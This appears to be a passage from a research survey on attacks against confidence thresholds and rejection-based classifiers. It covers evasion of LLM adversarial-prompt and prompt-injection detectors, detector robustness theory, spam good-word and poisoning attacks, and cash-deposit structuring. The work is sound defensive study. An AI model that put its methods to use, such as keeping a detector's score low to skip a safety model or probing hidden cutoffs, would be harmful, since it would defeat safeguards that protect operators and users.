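A newer detector looks for a change partway through a prompt. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, compute the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities at each point in the user's message. They compare it with the typical entropy over the system prompt and convert the difference into a standard score Zₜ. A running total then follows the rule

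Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ),

and the detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. One surprising word soon washes out because ordinary text pulls the total back toward zero. A hostile suffix that keeps entropy a little high adds up.

The test used 1,012 hostile prompts and 1,012 benign ones, chosen so that ordinary perplexity couldn't separate them. On Llama-2-7B, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.46 and the new detector had 0.88. The detector's F1 was 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best windowed perplexity filter. For example, a detector that caught 82% of the hostile prompts and flagged 18% of the benign ones would have an F1 of 0.82. False alarms might be rarer on everyday traffic, since the benign prompts in this test were unusually hard to tell apart from attacks.

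Some attacks in the benchmark kept perplexity low and some tried to evade a separate safety model, but none tried to keep W low. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also use W as a gate, so a prompt with a low score skips the safety model. This cut calls to that model by 17% to 22% on mostly benign traffic. An attacker who kept W low would avoid both the detector and the safety model.

Uncertainty in the answer can also reveal tampering. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) studies an attacker who sits between the user and the model and alters factual questions. The model's answers became more uncertain under attack, and classifiers trained on three uncertainty scores detected the three types of attack with average AUROCs of 94.8%, 86.7% and 89%. A single classifier for all three did worse, which matters because an operator doesn't know in advance which type to expect. Planted documents can have the opposite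 effect. Yigit-Sert found that models worded their mistakes more firmly after reading false passages.

Training on attacks seems to help more with text than it did with digit images in 2017, when it forced attackers to make changes only about 10% larger. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) tested detectors of instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads. PIGuard, an existing detector, did well against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 25% of the time. The paper's own detector also got worse under adaptive attack. Training it on paraphrased attacks cut the success rate of adaptive attacks to below 10% on one benchmark, with little harm to the agent's normal work, even though the detector had never trained on those adaptive attacks. Results varied considerably between types of task.

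### What a detection rate measures

A detector's robustness is the lowest detection rate that any attack within the attacker's means can bring about. Tests cover only one or a few attacks, so a detection rate measured only on non-adaptive attacks is an upper bound on robustness, and the true value may be far lower. The dropout detector caught 96% of adversarial inputs in such a test, but only 2% when the attack was designed to evade it.

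A failed adaptive attack also gives only an upper bound on a detector's robustness. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their first attempt, the dropout detector would have seemed to catch 60% of attacks by someone who knew exactly how it worked. Tramèr and colleagues recommend using older attacks, including adaptive attacks on other defences, as a sanity check and spending most of the effort on attacks built for the defence being tested. They point out that someone can build a worthless defence to stop any given attack.

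Every detection rate should come with a false alarm rate, and Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting detection at a false alarm rate of 1%. Suppose the support desk used a detector with that false alarm rate and received 200 hostile queries along with its 10,000 ordinary ones. At a 96% detection rate, the detector would catch 192 hostile queries and flag 100 ordinary ones. If attackers learned how it worked and detection fell to 2%, it would catch only 4 hostile queries and still flag 100 ordinary ones.

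## Does the option to reject make a classifier robust?

A classifier that can reject inputs should be harder to attack, because rejecting a doubtful input seems easier than classifying it correctly. The broken detectors of 2017 and 2020 don't settle whether this is true, because someone could still build a better one. Theoretical results are more conclusive. Against small changes to an input, the option to reject roughly doubles the size of change a classifier can withstand, though the gain shrinks when rejections are heavily penalized. Against arbitrary inputs, the gain can be much larger, but only under assumptions that most deployed gates don't meet.

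### When a rejection counts as an error

The robust error of a classifier f is the share of inputs on which an attacker can cause an error by changing the input by a distance of at most ε:

R(f, ε) = E[max 1{f(x′) ≠ y}], with the maximum over all x′ within ε of x.

Here y is the correct label, E averages over ordinary inputs, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. A rejection is not the correct label, so it counts as an error under this definition, and a classifier gains nothing by rejecting.

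Robust error with detection is more lenient because it counts a rejection as an error only if the input is unaltered. A classifier therefore can't get a perfect score by rejecting everything, but it can still score well by rejecting the inputs an attacker has altered.

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) tested confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), which Stutz and colleagues proposed in 2020. CCAT trains a network on attacked images with softened labels and rejects low-confidence inputs. On handwritten digits, it rejected only 1.82% of unaltered images. With changes of up to 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, it was robust on 75.5% of images if rejecting altered ones didn't count as an error. But for 99.3% of the images, a change of 0.02 or less was enough to cause a rejection. If each rejected image went to a person, almost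 anyone could force an escalation.

Chen and colleagues therefore make the loss for a rejection depend on r, the size of the change. Rejecting an unaltered input has a loss of 1, the same as a wrong label, and the loss never rises as r grows. In the step version, the loss is 1 up to some fraction of ε and 0 beyond it. In the ramp version, it is (1 − r/ε)ᵗ. With t = 2, the loss is 0.81 for rejecting an input altered by a tenth of ε and 0.25 for one altered by half of ε. The total robust loss is the average over inputs of the largest loss the attacker can cause on each, through either a wrong label or a rejection.

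The loss measures how avoidable a rejection was, on the reasoning that a classifier should still be correct after small changes, while large ones may leave it no better option than to reject. This doesn't match the operator's costs, since a clerk's time costs the same however much the attacker altered the claim.

### How much a band of rejection gains

A classifier can reject inputs close to its decision boundary, the surface where its label changes. Suppose it labels every ordinary input correctly, each of these inputs lies at least 0.75ε from the boundary, and the rejection band extends 0.25ε on either side. A change smaller than 0.5ε leaves the input outside the band, with the right label. A change of up to ε can push the input at most 0.25ε past the boundary, where the classifier still rejects it. Without the band, an attacker making changes of up to ε could get a wrong label for every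 input that lies between 0.75ε and ε from the boundary.

For two labels, Chen and colleagues prove a general version. Let the band extend δε on each side, and let rejections count as errors for changes of up to αε. The robust error at distance ε is then at most the original classifier's robust error, without rejection, at distance

ε′ = max{(α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε}.

The best choice of δ is (1 − α)/2, which gives ε′ = (1 + α)ε/2. If rejecting an altered input never counts as an error, α is 0 and the original classifier only has to withstand changes up to ε/2. If rejections count as errors for changes up to 0.5ε, α is 0.5 and it has to withstand changes up to 0.75ε. At α = 1 it has to withstand changes up to ε, so the option to reject gives no gain.

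A wider band also rejects more ordinary inputs. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove that, for any fixed decision boundary, enlarging the rejection region always raises nominal error (the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong or rejects) and lowers adversarial error (the share of attacked inputs that it labels wrongly). This happens because the added region contains some ordinary inputs that the classifier had labelled correctly and some attacked inputs that it had labelled wrongly.

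If the support desk raised its threshold and deferred another 500 answers, 490 of them correct, its nominal error would rise from 32.1% to 37.0%. The theorem nearly follows from the definitions, since a rejection counts toward the nominal error but not the other error. It also assumes a fixed boundary, so better training could still reduce both errors.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

A robust classifier can be used to build a robust detector, which is a classifier that can also reject inputs. Tramèr (2021) proved that a robust detector can also be used to build a robust classifier, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*.

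Take an ordinary input x with the right label y, and suppose a detector is robust on it at distance ε. This means that the detector labels x as y, and that it either labels every other input within ε of x as y or rejects it. An attacker now replaces x with x̂, which is at most ε/2 away. Tramèr's classifier sees only x̂ and does the following:

1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a label, the classifier outputs that label.
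2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs that input's label.

A label from the first step must be y, because x̂ is within ε of x and the detector gives no other label there. The search in the second step always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. If the search finds a different input x′, then x′ is at most ε/2 from x̂, which is at most ε/2 from x, so x′ is within ε of x and its label must also be y.

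The classifier therefore labels x correctly after any change of up to ε/2. This holds for every input on which the detector is robust, so the classifier's robust error at ε/2 is no higher than the detector's robust error with detection at ε. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

The search in the second step is an optimisation problem that no known method can solve reliably for a neural network, so the theorem doesn't provide a usable classifier. But it does show that the detector could, in principle, be turned into a robust classifier without any more training data.

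Tramèr argues that data, rather than computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images but does far worse on new ones. If data is the limit, a claim to detect attacks at distance ε deserves as much suspicion as a claim to classify correctly at ε/2. This is a judgement about current methods, not a theorem, since someone could build a strong detector that no one can turn into a fast classifier.

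### Checking published claims

Tramèr compared the accuracy under attack claimed for each of 14 published detectors with that of the best classifier then known at half the attack distance. Twelve of the claims, if true, would imply a classifier better than any known at the time.

One detector for CIFAR-10 photographs had 5% error on ordinary images, missed up to 19% of attacks and raised false alarms on up to 20% of ordinary images. Even if none of these failures overlapped, its robust accuracy would be 56%, compared with 10% for the best classifier against attacks limited to half the distance. The same detector's tests on digits allowed changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could have swapped one digit for another. The results claimed for Feinman and colleagues' detector implied a robust accuracy of at least 43% on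 CIFAR-10, compared with 36% for the best classifier.

A claim can pass this check and still be false. The claim for one noise-based detector was equivalent to 66%, which looked plausible because it was below the best classifier's 79%, but Tramèr and colleagues cut the detector's detection rate to 0%.

Certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof of robustness, fit the theory closely. With the option to reject, they were robust to changes about twice as large on a similar share of images. On CIFAR-10, a leading certified classifier was robust to changes of 4/255 of the brightness scale on 39% of images, and a certified detector was robust to changes of 8/255 on 37%. At 8/255 for the classifier and 16/255 for the detector, the figures were 33% and 32%.

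### Networks trained to reject

Chen and colleagues built a practical version of the rejection band, called consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). It starts from an adversarially trained network, runs a short attack on every input, and rejects the input if the attack finds a small change that would alter the label. For photographs, CPR's attack takes ten steps and searches a radius about a sixth of the distance allowed to the attacker. Chen and colleagues chose this radius so that CPR would reject about 5% of the ordinary images that the network labels correctly.

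CPR was tested against two kinds of adaptive attack. Forced escalation tries to get a barely altered image rejected, and gate evasion looks for a wrong label that survives CPR's own search. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images on which an attacker succeeded. In the last two columns, the attacker also succeeds if CPR rejects an image altered by up to 5% of the allowed distance.

| Method | Rejecting altered images is free | Rejecting tiny changes counts | Same, with attacks twice as large |
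|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 50.0% | 50.1% | 89.5% |
| CCAT | 72.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial training with CPR | 43.3% | 43.3% | 82.9% |

CCAT did worse than its designers had reported because these attacks were stronger than theirs. CPR did best, but attackers still succeeded on more than two images in five, and each decision requires ten extra gradient computations. Chen and colleagues also cite a benchmark on which the best adversarially trained networks were about 67% robust on CIFAR-10 without rejecting anything. Those networks aren't directly comparable with the ones in the table, but their robustness is some evidence that a better classifier can matter more than a reject option.

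Making a network harder to fool can make its confidence score less useful for deciding which answers to reject. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared many forms of adversarial training under the same conditions. Several raised accuracy under attack but made the confidence score worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Suppose one network gets 50 of 100 attacked images right and ranks all 50 above its mistakes. A gate that releases only the 50 most confident answers makes no errors. If a second network gets 60 right but ranks them no better than chance, the same gate releases about 20 errors. Ordinary adversarial training optimizes only for the correct label, so it does not specifically train the network to be less confident in its remaining mistakes.

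Sournac and colleagues propose evidential adversarial training, in which the network outputs an amount of evidence for each label. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the new total gives the probabilities. With three labels and no evidence, each label gets a probability of 1/3. With 9 units of evidence for one label and none for the others, that label gets 10/12, or 83%. During training, an attacker looks for image changes that distort this evidence the most, and the network learns to resist them.

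Sournac and colleagues report a better balance of accuracy and ranking than earlier methods. They compare the methods using AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks designed to cause wrong labels. An attack aimed at the uncertainty score could damage the ranking more.

### Inputs of any kind

A fraudster can write a claim from scratch instead of altering an ordinary one. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker choose any test inputs. An attacker who finds one mistake can then repeat it until the error rate is 100%. A gate that judges inputs one at a time won't catch this, because each copy may look ordinary on its own, although a thousand near-copies together look suspicious. The paper's method therefore collects a batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to reject.

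The method first trains an ordinary classifier h on labelled examples. It then looks for another classifier in the same family that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs. If it finds one, the training data can't show which of the two is right, so the method rejects every input on which they disagree. It repeats this until it finds no more such classifiers.

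With high probability, given n training examples and n test inputs, the error rate on the test inputs plus the rejection rate on ordinary ones is at most about √(d/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. The VC dimension d is the largest number of points that the family of classifiers can label in every possible way. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, this bound is about 3%, while the corresponding figure is 0.1% when test inputs come from the same source as the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can do better than order √(d/n) in general.

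The guarantee assumes that the correct labels follow one fixed rule from the chosen family. If the best rule in the family is wrong 1% of the time, no method can guarantee a combined rate below the order of 10%. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many hostile inputs the method rejects, and the method needs the batch of test inputs. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that the need for unlabelled test inputs is provable.

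The order of moves also matters. The attacker knows h and the algorithm, but has to choose the inputs before the method decides which to reject. With an ordinary gate, the operator sets the threshold first and the attacker can probe it. A refund desk could gain the advantage of moving second by holding claims until the end of the day, but a router has to decide at once.

### Hostile inputs in a stream

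*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that must decide on each input as it arrives. In each of T rounds, an attacker either injects an input or lets through an ordinary one from a fixed distribution. The learner, which doesn't know which it has received, predicts one of two labels or abstains, and then sees the correct label. Its error is the number of wrong predictions plus the number of abstentions on ordinary inputs, so abstaining on an injected input doesn't count as an error.

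Suppose a refund claim is valid if it is below some limit that the learner doesn't know. Past claims narrow the limit to a range. If the learner has to answer every time, an attacker can cause unlimited mistakes by sending claims from inside the range, because a range of real numbers can always be narrowed further.

Now suppose the learner can abstain and knows how ordinary claims are distributed. A new claim inside the range splits it in two, and the learner guesses that the limit is in the part with more ordinary claims. Each mistake removes at least half of the ordinary claims in the range. After at most 14 mistakes, the range contains fewer than one in 10,000 ordinary claims, and the learner abstains on anything inside it from then on. Over 10,000 rounds, it abstains on fewer than one ordinary claim on average, however many hostile ones arrive.

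Goel and colleagues extended this idea to any family of rules with finite VC dimension d, with an error of order d² log T when the learner knows the ordinary distribution. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, corrected inaccuracies in their arguments and covered noisy labels for threshold rules like the refund limit. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, reduced the number of mistakes to at most

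d · ln(1 + T)/ln(4/3),

with an expected two or fewer abstentions on ordinary inputs. For d = 1 and T = 10,000, that is 32 mistakes.

A learner that doesn't know the ordinary distribution does much worse. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that its error can be of order √T even when d = 1. They construct a stream of about √T blocks in which the learner can't tell which block contains the ordinary inputs. Each abstention has about a 1/√T chance of falling on an ordinary input, and each prediction has a similar chance of being wrong. The expected error over T rounds is therefore of order √T whatever the learner does.

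Blanchard and colleagues found the best possible trade-off against an attacker who fixes the injected inputs in advance. The operator chooses a number α from 0 up to 1, and the classifier then makes about T^α mistakes and abstains on about dT^(1−α) ordinary inputs. With T = 10,000 and d = 1, that is on the order of 100 of each, or 10 mistakes and 1,000 abstentions, depending on α.

In all of these results, abstaining on a hostile input carries no penalty, so they offer no protection against forced escalation. An attacker could send 10,000 queries that all end up with clerks, and the learner's error would still be zero. The learner also depends on being told about its mistakes, like the thresholds that learn from thumbs-down feedback.

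### What carries over to language models

Tramèr's theorem extends most easily to text, because it holds for any distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. Edit distance, the minimum number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another, satisfies it. A gate on headline classification that withstood any eight edits would therefore imply a classifier that withstood any four. That classifier would be infeasible to run, because it would have to search the texts within four edits of its input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token headline has about 3 × 10²² variants with four tokens replaced. But a claim to have built such a gate would still deserve as much suspicion as a claim to have built the classifier.

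The stream guarantees are much harder to apply. A neural network's VC dimension tends to be at least on the order of its number of weights, and DistilBERT, the scorer in FrugalGPT, has about 66 million. Blanchard and colleagues' bound would then allow about two billion mistakes in 10,000 queries, so it guarantees nothing. A linear rule that uses ten features of each answer has a VC dimension of 11, which lowers the bound to 352 mistakes. But that figure holds only if some linear rule on those features separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

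CPR and evidential training also rely on small continuous changes to an image. In *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, Bielik and Vechev (2020) trained networks to predict the types of variables and functions in programs, which are closer to language than images are. In their example, renaming one variable, which doesn't affect how the program runs, made the network predict two wrong types with a confidence of 0.9. Its confidence in two correct predictions fell to 0.6 and 0.4. A threshold of 0.8 would have accepted both errors and rejected both correct predictions.

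Adversarial training alone improved robustness by only 0 to 7%, depending on the network. An attacker can make a damaging edit in many places in a program hundreds of lines long. Bielik and Vechev got a 15% improvement by also letting the network abstain and removing the parts of the program that didn't affect the prediction, which left fewer useful places to edit.

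## How have people gamed spam, fraud and moderation thresholds?

Spammers and fraudsters were adapting to scores and cutoffs long before anyone attacked a language model cascade. They are limited by profit, since each change costs them something and a message that no longer sells anything isn't worth sending. Theories of robust rejection usually limit an attacker by distance instead, such as how much each pixel may change.

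A high spam score makes a filter hold a message back, whereas a high confidence score lets a model's answer through without escalation. A spammer therefore evades the filter by lowering the score, and a saboteur who wants to block honest mail has to raise it.

### Good words

Many early filters used naive Bayes, a method that adds up a weight for each word in a message. The weight is

log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)],

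so words that are more common in spam have positive weights and words that are more common in legitimate mail have negative ones. The total, plus a term for how common spam is overall, is the log of the odds that the message is spam. Suppose half of all mail is spam, which makes the extra term zero, and the filter blocks anything at least 90% likely to be spam. That corresponds to a total of 2.2.

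| Words in the message | Weight | Running total | Chance of spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| "prize" | +1.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| "free" | +1.2 | 2.7 | 94% |
| "claim" | +1.3 | 4.0 | 98% |
| Four words from ordinary business mail | −0.5 each | 2.0 | 88% |

Each of the four added words is only about 1.65 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, but together they get the message past the filter with the offer still readable.

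In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) counted how many such words a spammer needs. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users labelled. One used naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, which also adds up word weights but chooses them to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. The table gives the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam through.

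| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Backfires | Backfires |
| Common in ordinary English | 898 | 845 |
| Much more common in ordinary English than in spam | 112 | 149 |
| Tests words on the filter, keeps the first that work | 59 | 20 |
| Tests words on the filter, keeps the strongest | 29 | 9 |

Random words backfired because spammers were already padding their messages with them, so the filters had learned to associate odd words with spam. The second and third rows are for a spammer who picks the best of several collections of English text. The collection that worked best against one filter worked worst against the other, and choosing the wrong one raised the number of words needed from 112 to 257 for one filter and from 149 to 735 for the other.

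The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody attacked it, so an operator who compared the two on ordinary mail would have chosen it. But it was much easier to beat with test messages because it relied heavily on a few words. A single word, the one it most strongly associated with legitimate mail, carried 63% of the weight needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes.

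Testing words requires an account that the filter protects. The spammer starts with one blocked message and one delivered message and changes words until changing a single word switches the result. That leaves a message right at the threshold, so the spammer can tell whether another word helps by seeing whether the filter blocks the message. Finding the 20 words in the table took about 4,300 test messages on average, and finding the 9 strongest took about 69,000. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails delivered, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

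### A game with costs

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) had already described this contest as a game. The spammer gains 20 units for each spam message delivered and loses 1 for each word added, so the spammer will add up to 20 words to a message and give up if that doesn't get it past the filter. The operator gains 1 for each correct verdict, loses 1 for each spam message delivered, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message blocked, depending on the experiment.

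The filter's cutoff depends on the values assigned to correct decisions and errors, as in Chow's rule. With a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate message, the filter should block a message when the odds of spam exceed (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5, or a probability of about 85%. With a penalty of 1,000, the cutoff rises to 99.8%, so a spammer doesn't have to lower the filter's estimated probability of spam as much to get a message through.

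To counter the spammer, the filter works out which spam messages a spammer would have disguised as a given innocent-looking message with the least effort, and adds their probabilities to the probability that the message is spam. A message just below the cutoff, padded with the most innocent words available, then looks suspicious. Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The table shows the results with a penalty of 10.

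| Filter and attack | Spam delivered | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no attack | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary, words added | 481 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware, words added | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary, words replaced by synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware, words replaced by synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The adversary-aware filter undid almost all the damage from added words, but it had large advantages. It was given the spammer's exact costs and method, and it adapted after the spammer, who didn't expect it to. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning*, also from 2005, criticizes earlier work for assuming that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly.

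The results in the last column improve because the filter is designed on the assumption that any spammer who could disguise a message would have done so. It therefore treats an undisguised message within 20 words of the cutoff as legitimate, so a spammer who sent such a message without disguising it would get through.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the game continue for many rounds, and it never settled. When spammers overused an innocent word, the filter learned to treat it as a sign of spam. Spammers then dropped the word, the filter went back to treating it as innocent, and spammers started using it again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels.

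Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. Their attacks had cut the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and almost 100%. After they retrained the filters on 5,000 messages in which the spam carried the added words, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attacks. But the retraining and the test used the same list of 1,000 words, so the result shows only that a filter can recover from a list it has seen. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists.

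### Moving the cutoff

An operator can instead choose a cutoff with gaming in mind. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits students partly by the number of books in their parents' home, which correlates strongly with success at school. Parents who know the rule can fill an attic with unread books.

In the model, the school publishes its rule, and each applicant can then change their attributes at a cost. Being accepted is worth 1 and being rejected is worth −1, so an applicant will spend anything less than 2 to turn a rejection into an acceptance. Suppose each book costs 0.05 and the school wants to admit students who really have more than 100 books. An applicant will buy up to 39 books, since 40 would cost exactly 2. If the school sets the cutoff at 140, a family with 101 books buys 39 and gets in, while a family with 100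 would need 40 and so buys none. The higher cutoff therefore admits only the families that started with more than 100 books, as the school wanted.

This correction burdens honest applicants, since a family with 120 books must now buy 20 more. It also depends on everyone facing the same prices. A family that could buy books at half price would buy up to 79, so it could get in if it started with as few as 61.

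Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient method can come arbitrarily close to the best possible rule when costs are separable, which roughly means that the cost of a change depends only on the difference between a number assigned to the starting point and one assigned to the end point. With other costs, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) strengthens this result by showing that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can find even a rule that no small change would improve.

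If applicants can change an attribute freely, the best rule ignores it and scores only what is hard to fake. A spammer can easily add polite words, but removing the link to the malware defeats the purpose of the message. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using costs that roughly matched a spammer's lost revenue. It beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the cost estimates were somewhat wrong.

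Raising the cutoff works when every family can add about the same number of books, because the order of families near the cutoff stays the same. That condition doesn't hold for a language model's confidence score. In Li and colleagues' tests, false comments changed how right and wrong answers ranked by confidence, so a stricter threshold backfired.

### Poisoning the filter

Retraining gives attackers another way in, because some of the mail the filter learns from is theirs. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes attacks on SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes resembles a confidence gate because it has three verdicts. By default, it labels messages scoring up to 0.15 as legitimate, those above 0.9 as spam, and the rest as "unsure". Some email programs put unsure messages in a separate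 folder for the user to check, and others leave them in the inbox.

Nelson and colleagues consider marking legitimate mail as unsure nearly as bad as marking it as spam. A filter that marked everything unsure would save the user no time.

SpamBayes gives each word w a score between 0 and 1:

P(w) = N_H·N_S(w) / (N_H·N_S(w) + N_S·N_H(w)),

where N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training mail, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers that contain the word. It pulls the scores of rare words toward a default value, then combines up to 150 of the most telling words into a score for the whole message.

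An attacker sends messages full of words that appear in legitimate mail. The user or the filter correctly labels these obvious spam messages as spam, and the next round of training associates those words with spam. For example, if the training mail has 5,000 messages of each kind, and a supplier's name appears in 20 legitimate messages and 2 spam ones, its spam score is 0.09. If 101 attack messages contain the name, it appears in 103 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.83. A word that appears in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam ones also starts at 0.09 but rises only to 0.23. The attack therefore raises scores most for the uncommon words that identify a particular correspondent or project.

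In what Nelson and colleagues call a dictionary attack, a sender who knows nothing about the victim fills messages with as many words as possible. They tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most common words in Usenet discussion groups. The Usenet list worked better because it included slang and misspellings. The training mail came from a public collection based on Enron email. When 101 messages containing the Usenet list made up about 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages.

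The attack was less subtle than the 1% figure suggests. At 204 messages, the attack mail contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so each attack message was about 300 times as long as an average original message. A limit on message length would have stopped this version, though Nelson and colleagues expect attackers could adjust.

A focused attack needs less text and does more specific harm. For example, a contractor bidding for a job could send the customer spam containing rival companies' names, products and employees, so that the filter diverts the rivals' bids. In the experiment, the attacker guessed 30% of the words in each of 20 future messages and sent 300 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000. This changed how the filter classified 60% of the 20 targets. An attacker who knew most of the words could keep a message out of the inbox 90% of the time.

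### Two defences for SpamBayes

Nelson and colleagues tested each new message by training small filters with and without it and comparing their mistakes on 50 other messages. Every dictionary-attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cutoff between those figures caught every dictionary-attack message without flagging any ordinary spam. But the test couldn't identify focused attacks, because they affect how the filter classifies a message that hasn't arrived yet.

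The other defence adjusted the two thresholds to the scores the filter was currently giving. The dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so new thresholds might still separate them. With this defence, the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam and labelled only a moderate amount of it unsure. But it labelled almost all spam unsure, even when attack emails made up only 1% of the mail, so the user would have had to go through nearly all the spam by hand. Hu and Su's gate had the same drawback after they reset its thresholds using attacked questions.

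People had argued earlier about whether poisoning worked. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviews several tests, including one in which the poisoned filter became more likely to classify any message as spam. The researchers who ran that test proposed relying on a word's score only if an attacker would be unlikely to guess that the word is in the user's vocabulary, and moving the scores of common words to a neutral 0.5. This resembles ignoring attributes that are easy to fake, but it gives little protection against a competitor who knows the user's business well enough to guess the words.

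### Deposits under a reporting limit

Spammers have to discover a filter's threshold, but some thresholds are published in law. US banks must report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 for one person in one business day. Someone with $45,000 in cash can avoid the report by depositing $9,000 on each of five days. Banks and regulators call this practice structuring.

In 1986, Congress banned splitting up cash deposits to avoid a bank's reporting requirement. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a maximum prison term of five years, or ten if the person is also breaking another law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. The offence depends on the purpose of the deposits and doesn't require the cash to have come from crime, so a person who splits up legally earned savings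 to avoid the report also breaks the law.

A shop that takes in $9,500 a day leaves the same deposit record as a criminal who keeps each cash deposit under the $10,000 reporting threshold. *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued by the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network and four banking regulators, says that deposits near $10,000 don't by themselves oblige a bank to file a suspicious activity report. The bank has to file one if the transactions involve at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that someone designed them to avoid reporting. Splitting money among several banks or days to avoid reporting is still structuring, even if no single bank receives $10,000.

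The law backs up a simple cutoff on amounts with a judgement about a person's pattern of behaviour. Monitoring individual users, as Shafran and colleagues proposed for routers, works similarly.

The government can also raise or lower the cutoff. In September 2026, FinCEN renewed an order for money services businesses, such as check cashers and currency exchanges, in parts of Texas and New Mexico near the Mexican border. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026), they must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. Splitting $45,000 below that limit takes 46 transactions instead of five. Businesses must also report many more honest customers, and FinCEN encourages them to report signs of splitting below $1,000.

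Later that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House panel that the administration was moving toward relaxing reporting requirements for banks, as Hill (2026) reports in *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks*. Raising the limit to $20,000, for example, would mean fewer reports on ordinary customers, but three deposits of $15,000 would then be enough to hide the $45,000. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) adds that the Treasury may also consider how long a bank has known a customer. A long history with a bank is a good attribute in Hardt and colleagues' sense, because a fraudster can't produce one quickly.

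### Finding a hidden cutoff

Keeping a limit on a single number secret gives little protection. If a card issuer declined payments above a secret amount between $0 and $20,000, a fraudster could try the midpoint of the remaining range each time and find the limit to within $80 in eight tries. A model that weighs many features takes longer to map, as with the spam filters, which took thousands of test messages. Hardt and colleagues also regard secrecy as fragile, because details leak and outsiders can learn the rule from its decisions.

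Probing a fraud model is also harder and riskier than probing a spam filter. Each test payment needs a working card, leaves a record and may lead the bank to block the account. Someone who splits deposits to stay under a published limit doesn't need to run such tests, which may be why lawmakers had to make the splitting itself a crime.

### Toxicity scores

People have used the same tricks against moderation systems. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini and colleagues (2017) attacked a Google service that scores how toxic a comment is. They misspelled abusive words or put punctuation inside them, which sharply lowered the score even though readers could still understand the insult.

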